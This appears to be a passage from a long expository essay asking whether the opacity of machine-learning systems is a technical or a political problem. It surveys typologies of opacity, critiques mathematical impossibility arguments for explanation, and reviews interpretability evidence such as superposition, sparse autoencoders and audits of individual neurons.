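# Is the opacity of learned systems a technical or a political problem, and who is entitled to understand them?

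## What opacity means, and for whom

A learned system is software whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers a computer has fitted to data, rather than on rules a person wrote. Banks use learned systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses, and chatbots are learned systems too. People often call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot say how it turns one into the other. More generally, a system is opaque to a person or group that does not know its relevant workings.

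Researchers disagree about where the opacity comes from. Some attribute it to the mathematics, which they think is too complicated for anyone to follow. Others think that the owners of these systems mostly keep people from looking, and that owners find it convenient to say nobody understands them. Both camps use the phrase "black box", which *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) describes as both a diagnosis (we do not know how it works) and a political complaint (the public cannot scrutinise it). Much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these two meanings.

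### Why visible numbers can explain so little

Take a small neural network that scores loan applications. Twenty numbers about an applicant go in (income, age, existing debts and so on) and one number comes out, an estimate of the risk that the applicant will not repay. In between sit two layers of a hundred neurons each. A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

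output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

If every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the network has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 12,100 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

As Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the layout, the training procedure and the data, but they do not normally choose those weights. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a past borrower's record through the network, compares the score with what that borrower did, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The computer then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. After many passes over many borrowers' records, the error stops shrinking and the developers freeze the weights.

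From then on, anyone who has the file can read all of it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls the mathematical particulars of such a network fully transparent. It is harder to say what they mean. In an old-fashioned scoring formula, a plain weighted sum, the weight on debt is the extra risk per thousand euros owed, whoever the applicant is. But a weight of 0.37 linking neuron 14 in the first layer to neuron 62 in the second can't be translated into a statement about loans. It has no effect for applicants whose data make neuron 14 output zero, which depends on all twenty inputs. For everyone else, its effect depends on the other ninety-nine numbers arriving at neuron 62 and on what the next layer does with the result.

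A person could correctly recompute one applicant's score by hand, in about 12,100 multiplications, and still not know what the network bases the score on. Zednik adds that the useful description may not be one of single weights, since researchers have found that many networks represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to individual parameters. How much people can learn through better methods than reading the weights one by one is an empirical question.

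### Kinds of not knowing

Many later writers start from the typology in Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which separates three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is available. The third arises from the way learning algorithms work at scale. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason and assign meaning. A trained credit model, for example, may rely on patterns that don't correspond to any of the named considerations a loan officer would weigh.

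The forms of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure, meaning the release of information about a system to a defined audience, ends secrecy. Education, or help from an expert who can translate, overcomes illiteracy. None of these remedies does much about the mismatch.

Most of this literature borrows a philosophical definition of opacity from work on scientific simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Zednik takes a relevant element to be one that the agent could cite to explain some other part of the process, or its output. Opacity is therefore relative to an agent, and it can end. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that other writers do not keep to this,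 and treat opacity sometimes as a property of the machine and sometimes as a human predicament. Read literally, the requirement to know "all" relevant elements makes a pocket calculator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. But Humphreys lets what counts as relevant vary with the kind of process, and one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Anyone who calls a system opaque therefore still has to say what they needed to know and for what purpose.

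Humphreys also defines a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis would shrink what is impossible. Humphreys's own text mostly supports that reading. He writes about what no group of humans can do "in practice", and he grants that opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate. Essential opacity in this sense is weaker than opacity in principle, which no amount of access, skill or effort would remove for human beings. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls opacity in principle "deep opacity" and distinguishes it from the "standard" case, where the experts do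 not know what the system does, and the "shallow" case, where only the people affected don't.

Writers move rather easily from the weaker claim to the stronger one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), for instance, holds that machine learning will often bring opacity in principle, because the systems form their own models of patterns in data. But the fact that nobody wrote the rules does not show that nobody could discover them. Humphreys gave a better argument when he later extended the idea to neural networks. In Ratti's reconstruction (*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026), a network's content is implicit and spread over many units, so scientists may be unable to translate it into the terms of their own discipline. Ratti thinks Humphreys's conclusion was too gloomy, since scientists keep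 control over other parts of the process.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that even skilled people with access to a program may lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists understood what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but found coding errors in them only when they compared the results. And if a score for the risk of reoffending relies on arrest records from a place where the police arrest one group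 more readily than another, people can discover this only by learning how the data were produced, because neither the algorithm nor the code will show it.

Creel's main point about neural networks is that there are two algorithms to know. Developers know the training procedure but not the procedure that training produced, and tracing every neuron's response does not reveal it. Creel allows that in smaller networks one can at least see how the code carries out the learned procedure. Duede denies even that and says that deep networks lack both functional and structural transparency. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the learning process from the opacity of a finished model's predictions. Training can be opaque too, because a developer can know the rule that updates the weights without knowing why it led to these weights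 and not others.

### One loan model and the people around it

Suppose that a bank buys the loan network from a vendor. This scenario builds on an example in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which listed the parties around a lending model and what each would want from it. Zednik then added details to the example.

The applicant, whom the model scores at 0.794, is the decision subject, the person about whom the system supports a decision. The bank turns her down and tells her that "the system has decided". She faces secrecy, and if the bank could find out the reasons for the decision, this is what Müller calls shallow opacity. Publishing the weights would not help her much, because illiteracy would then keep her from understanding them. She needs a short account of what drove the score and what she could change, which the bank may hesitate to give for fear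 that applicants will game the model. Somebody also has to know the reasons before anybody can tell her, so if the vendor's own staff don't know them, she faces that problem as well as her own.

The bank clerk's difficulties are more basic. He has to know that the date of birth is entered as year, month, day, and that 0.794 means high risk, not a good score. This is illiteracy, which a decent manual and an afternoon's training would cure. A loan officer who has to defend the recommendation needs more. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) works through a similar case and uses different techniques for the officer, who wants to check that the model's recommendations are justified, and for the rejected customer, who wants an explanation based on his own profile.

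The vendor's engineer has the code, the weights and the training data, and she knows the mathematics. If asked why two similar applicants scored 0.31 and 0.79, she can replay both calculations and still have no answer she would want to defend. Her difficulty is purely the mismatch Burrell describes. She could try to reverse-engineer the network's computations, which has become a research field of its own, called mechanistic interpretability. An easier method is to train a simple, readable model to copy the network's scores and then explain the copy. But the copy may agree with the network on most applicants while computing the scores differently, in which case the explanation is plausible without being faithful to what the network computes. The vendor could also replace the network with a model designed to be readable. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021)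 presents a two-layer risk model in which every unit of the hidden layer is a meaningful subscale, so a person can follow a score all the way through and the engineer's kind of opacity hardly arises.

A regulator wants to know whether the model treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. If she has the legal power to demand the files, she can get past secrecy, but she then needs staff who can read them. She can answer part of her question without looking inside the model, by changing the birthplace in a test application and watching the score, or by comparing error rates for native and foreign-born borrowers. The test application will mislead her if the model uses postcode as a proxy for birthplace, and neither check will reveal that loan officers ten years ago wrote their prejudices into the training records. For that she needs the history of the data, which is Creel's run level.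 She faces the engineer's problem only if she insists on knowing which internal combination of features produces the score.

The outside researcher has the engineer's skills but not her access, so his obstacle is secrecy. Disclosure would put him in the engineer's position, but how much he could then understand depends on the model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. COMPAS is a black box because a company owns it, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. For a system like that, disclosure might well be enough for him to understand it.

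### Two theses that evidence could bear on

The technical thesis is that capable people with the weights, the code, the training data and plenty of time would still be unable to answer important questions about a system's behaviour. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) takes this position. It holds that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output, and that this opacity is an enduring property of such systems. The thesis has a modest version, that people cannot answer these questions now, and an ambitious one, that they never will, but evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second. A correct explanation of how a large network produces some important behaviour would count against both, at least for that behaviour.

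If the political thesis is right, most harmful opacity will disappear once the people in control have to give access and document what they did. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) defend a version of this thesis in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They accept that some models are very hard to understand and that readable ones can perform worse, though often only slightly. But they think people overstate the importance of this, because the decision-maker chooses the model, and because a company can disclose the objectives, training data and error patterns of even the most inscrutable model. A serious harm that stayed hidden from people with full access and good documentation would count against their view.

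Both theses can be true of the same system. The technical thesis concerns whether anything remains unexplained after access is granted, and the political thesis concerns how much of the harm access removes. Suppose the bank's model turns down good borrowers because of those prejudiced old records. Documentation of the data would expose this, but the engineer still couldn't say what neuron 62 is for. The theses conflict only over harm caused by what remains unexplained, such as when a network penalises people for a combination of traits that has no name and that no table of error rates by group would reveal. Definitions cannot settle how common such harm is.

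The remaining opacity might also be harmless. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining how it works, if independent methods check its results. Lending offers poorer checks because a bank learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. Müller points out that a refused applicant who asks why wants a justification as well as a cause. A good record of predicting defaults does not provide that justification.

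## Mathematical arguments that full explanation is impossible

The ambitious version of the technical thesis, that people will never be able to answer certain questions about a learned system, is hard to support by experiment, because researchers who fail to explain something today may just have poor tools. A proof would be better evidence, and several writers have offered one, along with looser arguments from the nature of training and the history of AI. But any such proof has to start from a definition of explanation, and what it establishes depends heavily on that definition.

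### Explanations as shorter programs

The most general proofs use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given string or computes a given function. A string of 01 repeated a million times has two million digits, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is tiny. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, and the shortest program that prints them more or less lists them. Switching to another programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians can still prove things about it.

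Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people, meaning that its Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is below some limit. The complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), g must differ from f on at least one input. If g gave the same output as f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

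The bank's loan network has 12,100 weights. At 32 bits per weight, it can be written down in 387,200 bits, so its complexity is at most slightly more than that. If no shorter program computes the same scores, any shorter explanation gets some possible applicant's score wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how many scores would be wrong, or by how much. Rao adds a lower bound on the worst error, but it is only the smallest gap between two possible outputs. If the bank reports scores to three decimals, the bound guarantees only an error of at least 0.001 for one conceivable applicant.

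Counting shows how few functions have short descriptions. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1 descriptions of up to 100 bits, and each describes at most one function. So fewer than one function in 10²⁷⁷ has a description that short.

Most of these functions have no short description that is even roughly right. For a function picked at random, the chance that any description of up to 100 bits gets three quarters of the answers right is below one in 2⁸³. Rao claims the same for descriptions almost as long as the full list of answers. That is too strong, because a description that lists 600 of the 1,024 answers and gives the more common answer for the rest would be wrong on at most 212 inputs, about a fifth of the total.

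But trained networks aren't functions picked at random. With a random function, you could see 1,000 of the answers and still know nothing about the other 24, so training would be useless. When a network predicts well on cases it hasn't seen, the answers must follow some pattern, and a short description might capture it. This doesn't prove that a short and nearly accurate description exists, because the network may also have picked up a lot of accidental detail, but it does mean the counting argument can't rule one out.

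Rao also argues that explanations must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao divides the space of inputs into a grid and lists one output per cell. For the loan network, with twenty inputs and ten steps for each, that makes 10²⁰ cells. However, this shows only that so many entries would be enough, and the network itself computes its outputs with 12,100 numbers. Rao states a matching lower bound for every function whose output changes at a limited rate, but this can't be right as stated, because a function that always returns the same score meets the condition and takes one line to explain. Rao is more hopeful about real data, which often vary in far fewer ways than the number of measurements suggests. If data with 1,000 measurements per example lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the calculation drops from 1,000 to 10.

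### Copying a system and explaining it

A directory service might store a million ten-digit phone numbers, all assigned at random. No program could reproduce its answers in much less than 33 million bits. Yet anyone can explain in one sentence that the service looks up a name and returns the number stored next to it. By Rao's definition, that sentence isn't an explanation, because nobody could work out a single phone number from it. Rao uses "explanation" to mean a substitute for the system, a smaller program that does the same job, but people who ask for an explanation rarely want that.

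Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. It is a property of the function a program computes, so a tidy program and a deliberately scrambled one that give the same outputs have the same complexity, even though the scrambled one is much harder for a programmer to understand and maintain. Good explanations are often longer than what they explain. A textbook chapter about a twenty-line program is longer than the program, and the complexity gap theorem doesn't limit explanations of that kind.

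The proof applies to a payroll program as much as to a neural network, because it doesn't depend on training, weights or neurons. It also applies to a brain or an economy insofar as a computable function describes it. Still, a neurologist can explain why a stroke paralysed a patient's left arm without a program that reproduces the patient's brain. A payroll program with five million lines probably has no short equivalent, but the people who maintain it can find out why it underpaid someone. They have named functions, documentation and perhaps a colleague who remembers the reason for an unusual overtime rule. The bank's engineer has nothing like this for the loan network. This difference in organisation matters a great deal, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure it.

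### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add two things that Rao's theorem leaves out: how well the system performs and how hard its task is. They argue that four conditions can't all hold together. The environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Since interpretability is hard to define, they replace it with shortness, on the grounds that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read. Their inequality uses these terms:

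- The environment is the probability distribution that inputs and correct outputs come from. "Expected" means averaged over it.
- The log perplexity of an output is −log₂ of the probability that the system gave it. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of 1/8, that is 3 bits. Lower is better.
- A completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on an input is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
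- The conditional complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the input.

The result is then:

expected log perplexity + expected explanation length + small terms ≥ expected conditional complexity

All quantities are in bits. One small term is a constant that is the same for every AI system, and the other grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

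The proof uses the faithful explanation to build a program that produces the correct output from the input. From the explanation, you can calculate the probability the system assigns to each output. You can then give every output a code, with shorter codes for more probable outputs, so that the code for the correct output is about as long as its log perplexity. The explanation and that code together form the program, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program, which is the conditional complexity.

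So if the environment is complex enough, a system can't combine good performance with an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. Developers usually can't simplify the environment, and Suzuki and Wang assume that people won't give up good performance or readable explanations. They therefore recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. This isn't necessary if people accept a simpler model that performs worse. The bank could do this, and a short description of the simpler model might then be complete.

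The inequality doesn't always make the explanation long, though. Suppose the correct output is a thousand fair coin tosses. The conditional complexity is about 1,000 bits, but so is the log perplexity of the best possible model, and "all sequences are equally likely" is a complete explanation of that model. The explanation has to be long only if the outputs are hard to compress and the model can still predict them. In Suzuki and Wang's extreme example, the correct answer is always the same long, patternless string. A model that predicts this string has to contain it, and so does a faithful explanation of the model.

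For a single input, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A program can produce the output by simply printing it, so the conditional complexity is never much more than the output's length. For a three-digit loan score, this limit is about ten bits. For a 500-word chatbot answer, an explanation of the same length would satisfy the inequality, and a person could read it in about two minutes. The required explanation can be much longer when it must cover many inputs. If we treat all million names in the directory as one input and their numbers as one output, a faithful explanation of a system that gets them right needs about 33 million bits. A large language model stores a huge number of unrelated facts, so a faithful explanation of it would probably also have to be very long.

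Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's published code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation of it. A model with seven billion parameters, at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. They estimate that someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take fourteen years. At that rate, the bank's engineer could read the loan network's weights in under an hour and still not understand the network. Shortness is therefore not enough to make an explanation understandable, and Suzuki and Wang claim only that it is necessary. Even that claim is doubtful for texts that people consult without reading them through, such as a phone directory.

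The proof covers only completely faithful explanations, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. It puts no limit on an explanation that is right about 99.9% of cases, or about every case anyone cares about.

### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation may exist and still be hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. They compared decision trees, weighted sums and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. For the refused loan applicant, they would ask for the smallest number of answers she would have to change to get the loan, and the smallest set of her answers that guarantees a refusal whatever the others are. They would also ask whether a particular set of answers guarantees a refusal and, if some of her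 answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to acceptance.

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | quick | quick | hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set of answers that guarantees it | hard (NP-complete) | quick | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Whether a given set guarantees it | quick | quick | hard (coNP-complete) |
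| Number of completions that lead to acceptance | quick | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

"Quick" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves the hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They haven't proved this, so these results rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

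Neural networks come out worst overall in the table, which fits the common view that they are harder to interpret. Between decision trees and weighted sums, neither is easier on every question. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is hard for decision trees, which people often recommend for their readability, but easy for weighted sums. The counting question is harder for weighted sums than for trees. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption and with a limit on how precise the weights are, the fewest-changes question is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

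These results concern the worst case. If a problem is hard in this sense, no method is quick for every possible network and applicant, but a method may still be quick for the networks that banks actually use. Small problems can also be easy whatever their complexity class. If the loan network's twenty inputs were all yes-or-no answers, there would be 1,048,576 possible applications, and a computer could score them all in seconds. With thousands of inputs, it could not score every possible application. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work and say future analyses should look for the features that make a model difficult to interpret in practice.

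Similar reasoning applies to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that account for some behaviour. Barceló and colleagues prove that neural networks can imitate any logical formula. Suppose a network imitates a long formula, and someone proposes that its circuit is a stripped-down part that always outputs 0. The proposal is right only if no combination of inputs makes the formula true, and checking that is a classic hard problem. So we shouldn't expect a quick method that can verify any proposed circuit on all possible inputs. Researchers can test a circuit on a sample of inputs instead, but experimenters have sometimes found several different circuits that pass this test for the same network.

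Hardness of this kind concerns how long a computer takes to find an explanation. The smallest set of answers that guarantees a refusal might be three items long, and the applicant can read it in a moment once a computer has found it. Faster computers, or a method that suits the networks in actual use, could shorten that time, so these results don't establish opacity in principle.

### Training as a complex system

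A different argument starts from how networks are trained. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* treats training as a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem. The weights at a given moment are the system's state, the update rule changes that state, and the training data are the environment. The paper identifies three properties that make natural systems hard to understand and finds all three in training.

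One argument concerns sensitivity to the starting point. The standard illustration is a formula from population biology that turns each value x into the next value, 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten steps, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. The method of choosing a neural network's random initial weights can matter in a similar way. In one experiment, a network learned its task with one method but failed with another that differed in a single parameter.

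Training also involves feedback, because how far each weight moves depends on all the other weights, and its new value then affects how they move at the next step. Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In another experiment, changing a single training image, too slightly for people to see, reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

The paper concludes that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a training process without these properties would be a very different kind of learning. It also concludes that the opacity isn't due to lack of access or the limits of human minds. The evidence shows that experts often can't predict how a training run will go. But they can observe more than meteorologists, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly. Developers have the exact update rule, the data and the initial weights, as the paper acknowledges, so they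 can record every step of a run.

It also doesn't follow that the finished network can't be explained. Nobody could retrace every mutation that led to the human eye, but anatomists can explain how the eye works. Even the process may be easier to understand at a coarser level. The paper's own example of feedback is predators and prey. Biologists can't calculate what each animal will do, but they can write equations for the two populations. The paper suggests looking for similar simplifications in machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that reducing opacity, other than by building interpretable models from the start, might be "a pipe dream".

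A related argument rests on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to run it. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reports Wolfram's view that insisting on understandable machine learning would cut it off from the power of such processes. This may be true of some systems, but explaining a result afterwards is a different task from predicting it faster than the system can compute it. A person can understand why each step of a process happens and still have to run it to learn the result.

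### Could an expert system replace whatever rules can explain?

Cheng's own argument is about large language models and relies on history. In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules the researchers wrote after interviewing specialists. Cheng argues that if someone could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would in effect be an expert system. But forty years of experience show that expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

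The argument is weakest where it appeals to experience. Expert systems failed to match language models when people wrote the rules by asking experts what they knew. This tells us little about rules that researchers might one day extract from a trained network, which would form a kind of expert system nobody has built. In one sense these rules already exist, since a network's arithmetic is a long list of instructions to multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Cheng would presumably reply that such a list isn't human-readable, but that reply depends on what "human-readable" means. If it means short, the argument needs something like Rao's theorem and has the same problems.

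The conclusion would not follow even if the rest of the argument worked. If no readable set of rules covers everything a language model does, there could still be a readable account of how it adds two numbers or translates a particular phrase, and these are valuable capabilities. Cheng accepts that partial and approximate explanations are possible and useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same.

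Cheng's second argument that rules must fail draws on a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text, in which a butcher called Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect ease. As Cheng reads it, the best angle for the knife depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the last cut and much else, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng argues that language and logic deal in separate items and so can't capture quantities that continuously depend on one another. But equations routinely describe such quantities, such as the populations of predators and prey. A language model is also made of separate items, since it is a finite list of numbers in a digital computer.

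Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the models could not explain themselves. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. It doesn't stop a system from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written programs that print their own source code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, someone would have to explain the larger system too. But if people can check the explanation against the model's behaviour, they don't need to understand the system that produced it.

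### From the theorems to regulation

According to Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem, no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. The proof assumes that people can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity. Any explanation of a more complex model that people can understand will be imperfect, and Rao says the error stops being negligible as the gap between the model and the human limit widens.

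That last step doesn't follow. Rao supports it with the lower bound on error described above, but that bound is the smallest gap between two possible outputs, which stays the same however complex the model becomes. A model could follow a one-page rule for 99% of possible applicants and give the other 1% answers without any pattern. Its complexity would grow without limit as the number of possible applicants grew, but the one-page rule would still be right for 99% of them. For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem does hold if regulators consider one wrong answer about one conceivable applicant intolerable, though it's hard to see why they would.

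Rao suggests that some existing rules, such as Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, may already require the impossible. On Rao's account, the article requires systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output" while remaining accurate. But users can interpret one output without a short program that reproduces every output. The complexity gap theorem would make a law impossible to satisfy if the law demanded a short set of rules that matches a complex model in every case. Rao is right to warn against requirements of "full explainability" that don't specify how much error is acceptable.

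Rao's more useful proposal is to tie each requirement to a purpose. A regulator would specify which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable, what form the explanation should take and how complex it may be. Narrowing the inputs cannot make an explanation harder to find, because one that is accurate everywhere is also accurate in any smaller region. For the refused applicant, the relevant inputs might be applications that differ from hers in one or two answers, and the explanation might be a list of the changes that would have got her the loan. None of the theorems rules out such a list, and the bank can check it by running the altered applications through the network.

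## Laboratory studies of the insides of trained networks

The impossibility proofs still allow many useful explanations, so researchers have to study the insides of trained networks to find out how much of them people can understand. Most people who work in mechanistic interpretability assume that humans can understand much of how a network behaves if it has learned general methods rather than memorised answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption explanatory optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong version is that people can understand everything important about such a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, while the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

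The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could ever get across to people. A network may well use concepts that people don't have yet, but people could learn some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that alien concepts are rare. They say only that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version of the conjecture is true. They also leave open how to measure "most", which matters a great deal. In October 2026, one researcher could account for more than 90% of what he counted in a language model, while another put the understood share of the best models below 0.01%.

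Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim had chess grandmasters learn ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, by solving puzzles without verbal explanations. The players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how fully. So people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the test can't show how many others nobody could turn into puzzles. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, but he thinks new tools might break these into manageable pieces.

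### Why single neurons looked unreadable

An obvious way to study a network is to pick a neuron, find the inputs that make its output largest, and see what they have in common. This often worked in early image networks, but some neurons responded to things with no apparent connection. A well-known example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

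The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores them in combinations of neurons. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 might mean chair, and 2 and 3 might mean bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so the network gains nothing, but a thousand neurons make 499,500. But when a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, and later neurons receive the same signal whether or not there is bread as well. The scheme therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together, which are usually unrelated. If networks work like this, someone who studies neuron 1 alone will find a meaningless mixture of cats and chairs.

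Researchers would then have to undo the packing before they could study anything. Their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the outputs of the first. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild the outputs x of a whole layer of neurons:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any input. Researchers then try to name the features instead of the neurons.

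This has the same weakness as explaining the bank's loan network through a simpler copy, because researchers end up explaining the second model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the reconstruction is imperfect and that nobody can interpret the error it leaves. Some of the features are also polysemantic.

### Cammarata's second look at the evidence

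Nick Cammarata helped convince the field that superposition occurs. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a place in InceptionV1 where a representation of cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in this combination for later neurons to read. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that they were wrong, because no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published example. He has also changed his mind about the car-and-cat neuron, which he now thinks responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

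Cammarata also tested whether InceptionV1 mixed concepts because it had too few neurons. If so, a new version with no more neurons should mix them just as badly. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones only covered broader categories, rather than combining more unrelated things as would be expected from superposition. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds.

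This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the trouble in InceptionV1, although "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's judgment. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent than an image classifier.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. A neuron in such a model multiplies two weighted sums, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two directions separately, as "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

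Many of the offshoots fit a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one case comes to respond to a neighbouring one as well during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. In the same year, a rater in an Anthropic study of a small language model scored neurons out of 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0. The 1.7% figure and the 90% figure from three years later aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models, tools and criteria, and because the first counts neurons while the second counts poles. If a neuron's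 two poles were independent, 90% of poles would mean that only 81% of neurons had one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on which responses count as a job. One neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other sea voyages and steam engines. An auditor who counts only strong responses will find one job, while one who also counts weak responses might find three. His audit tool could also overcount. It looked only at the preceding words, so it sometimes reported an unrelated job when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". He kept the figure in the essay mainly because early reviewers wanted a concrete number.

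### How well a description fits a neuron

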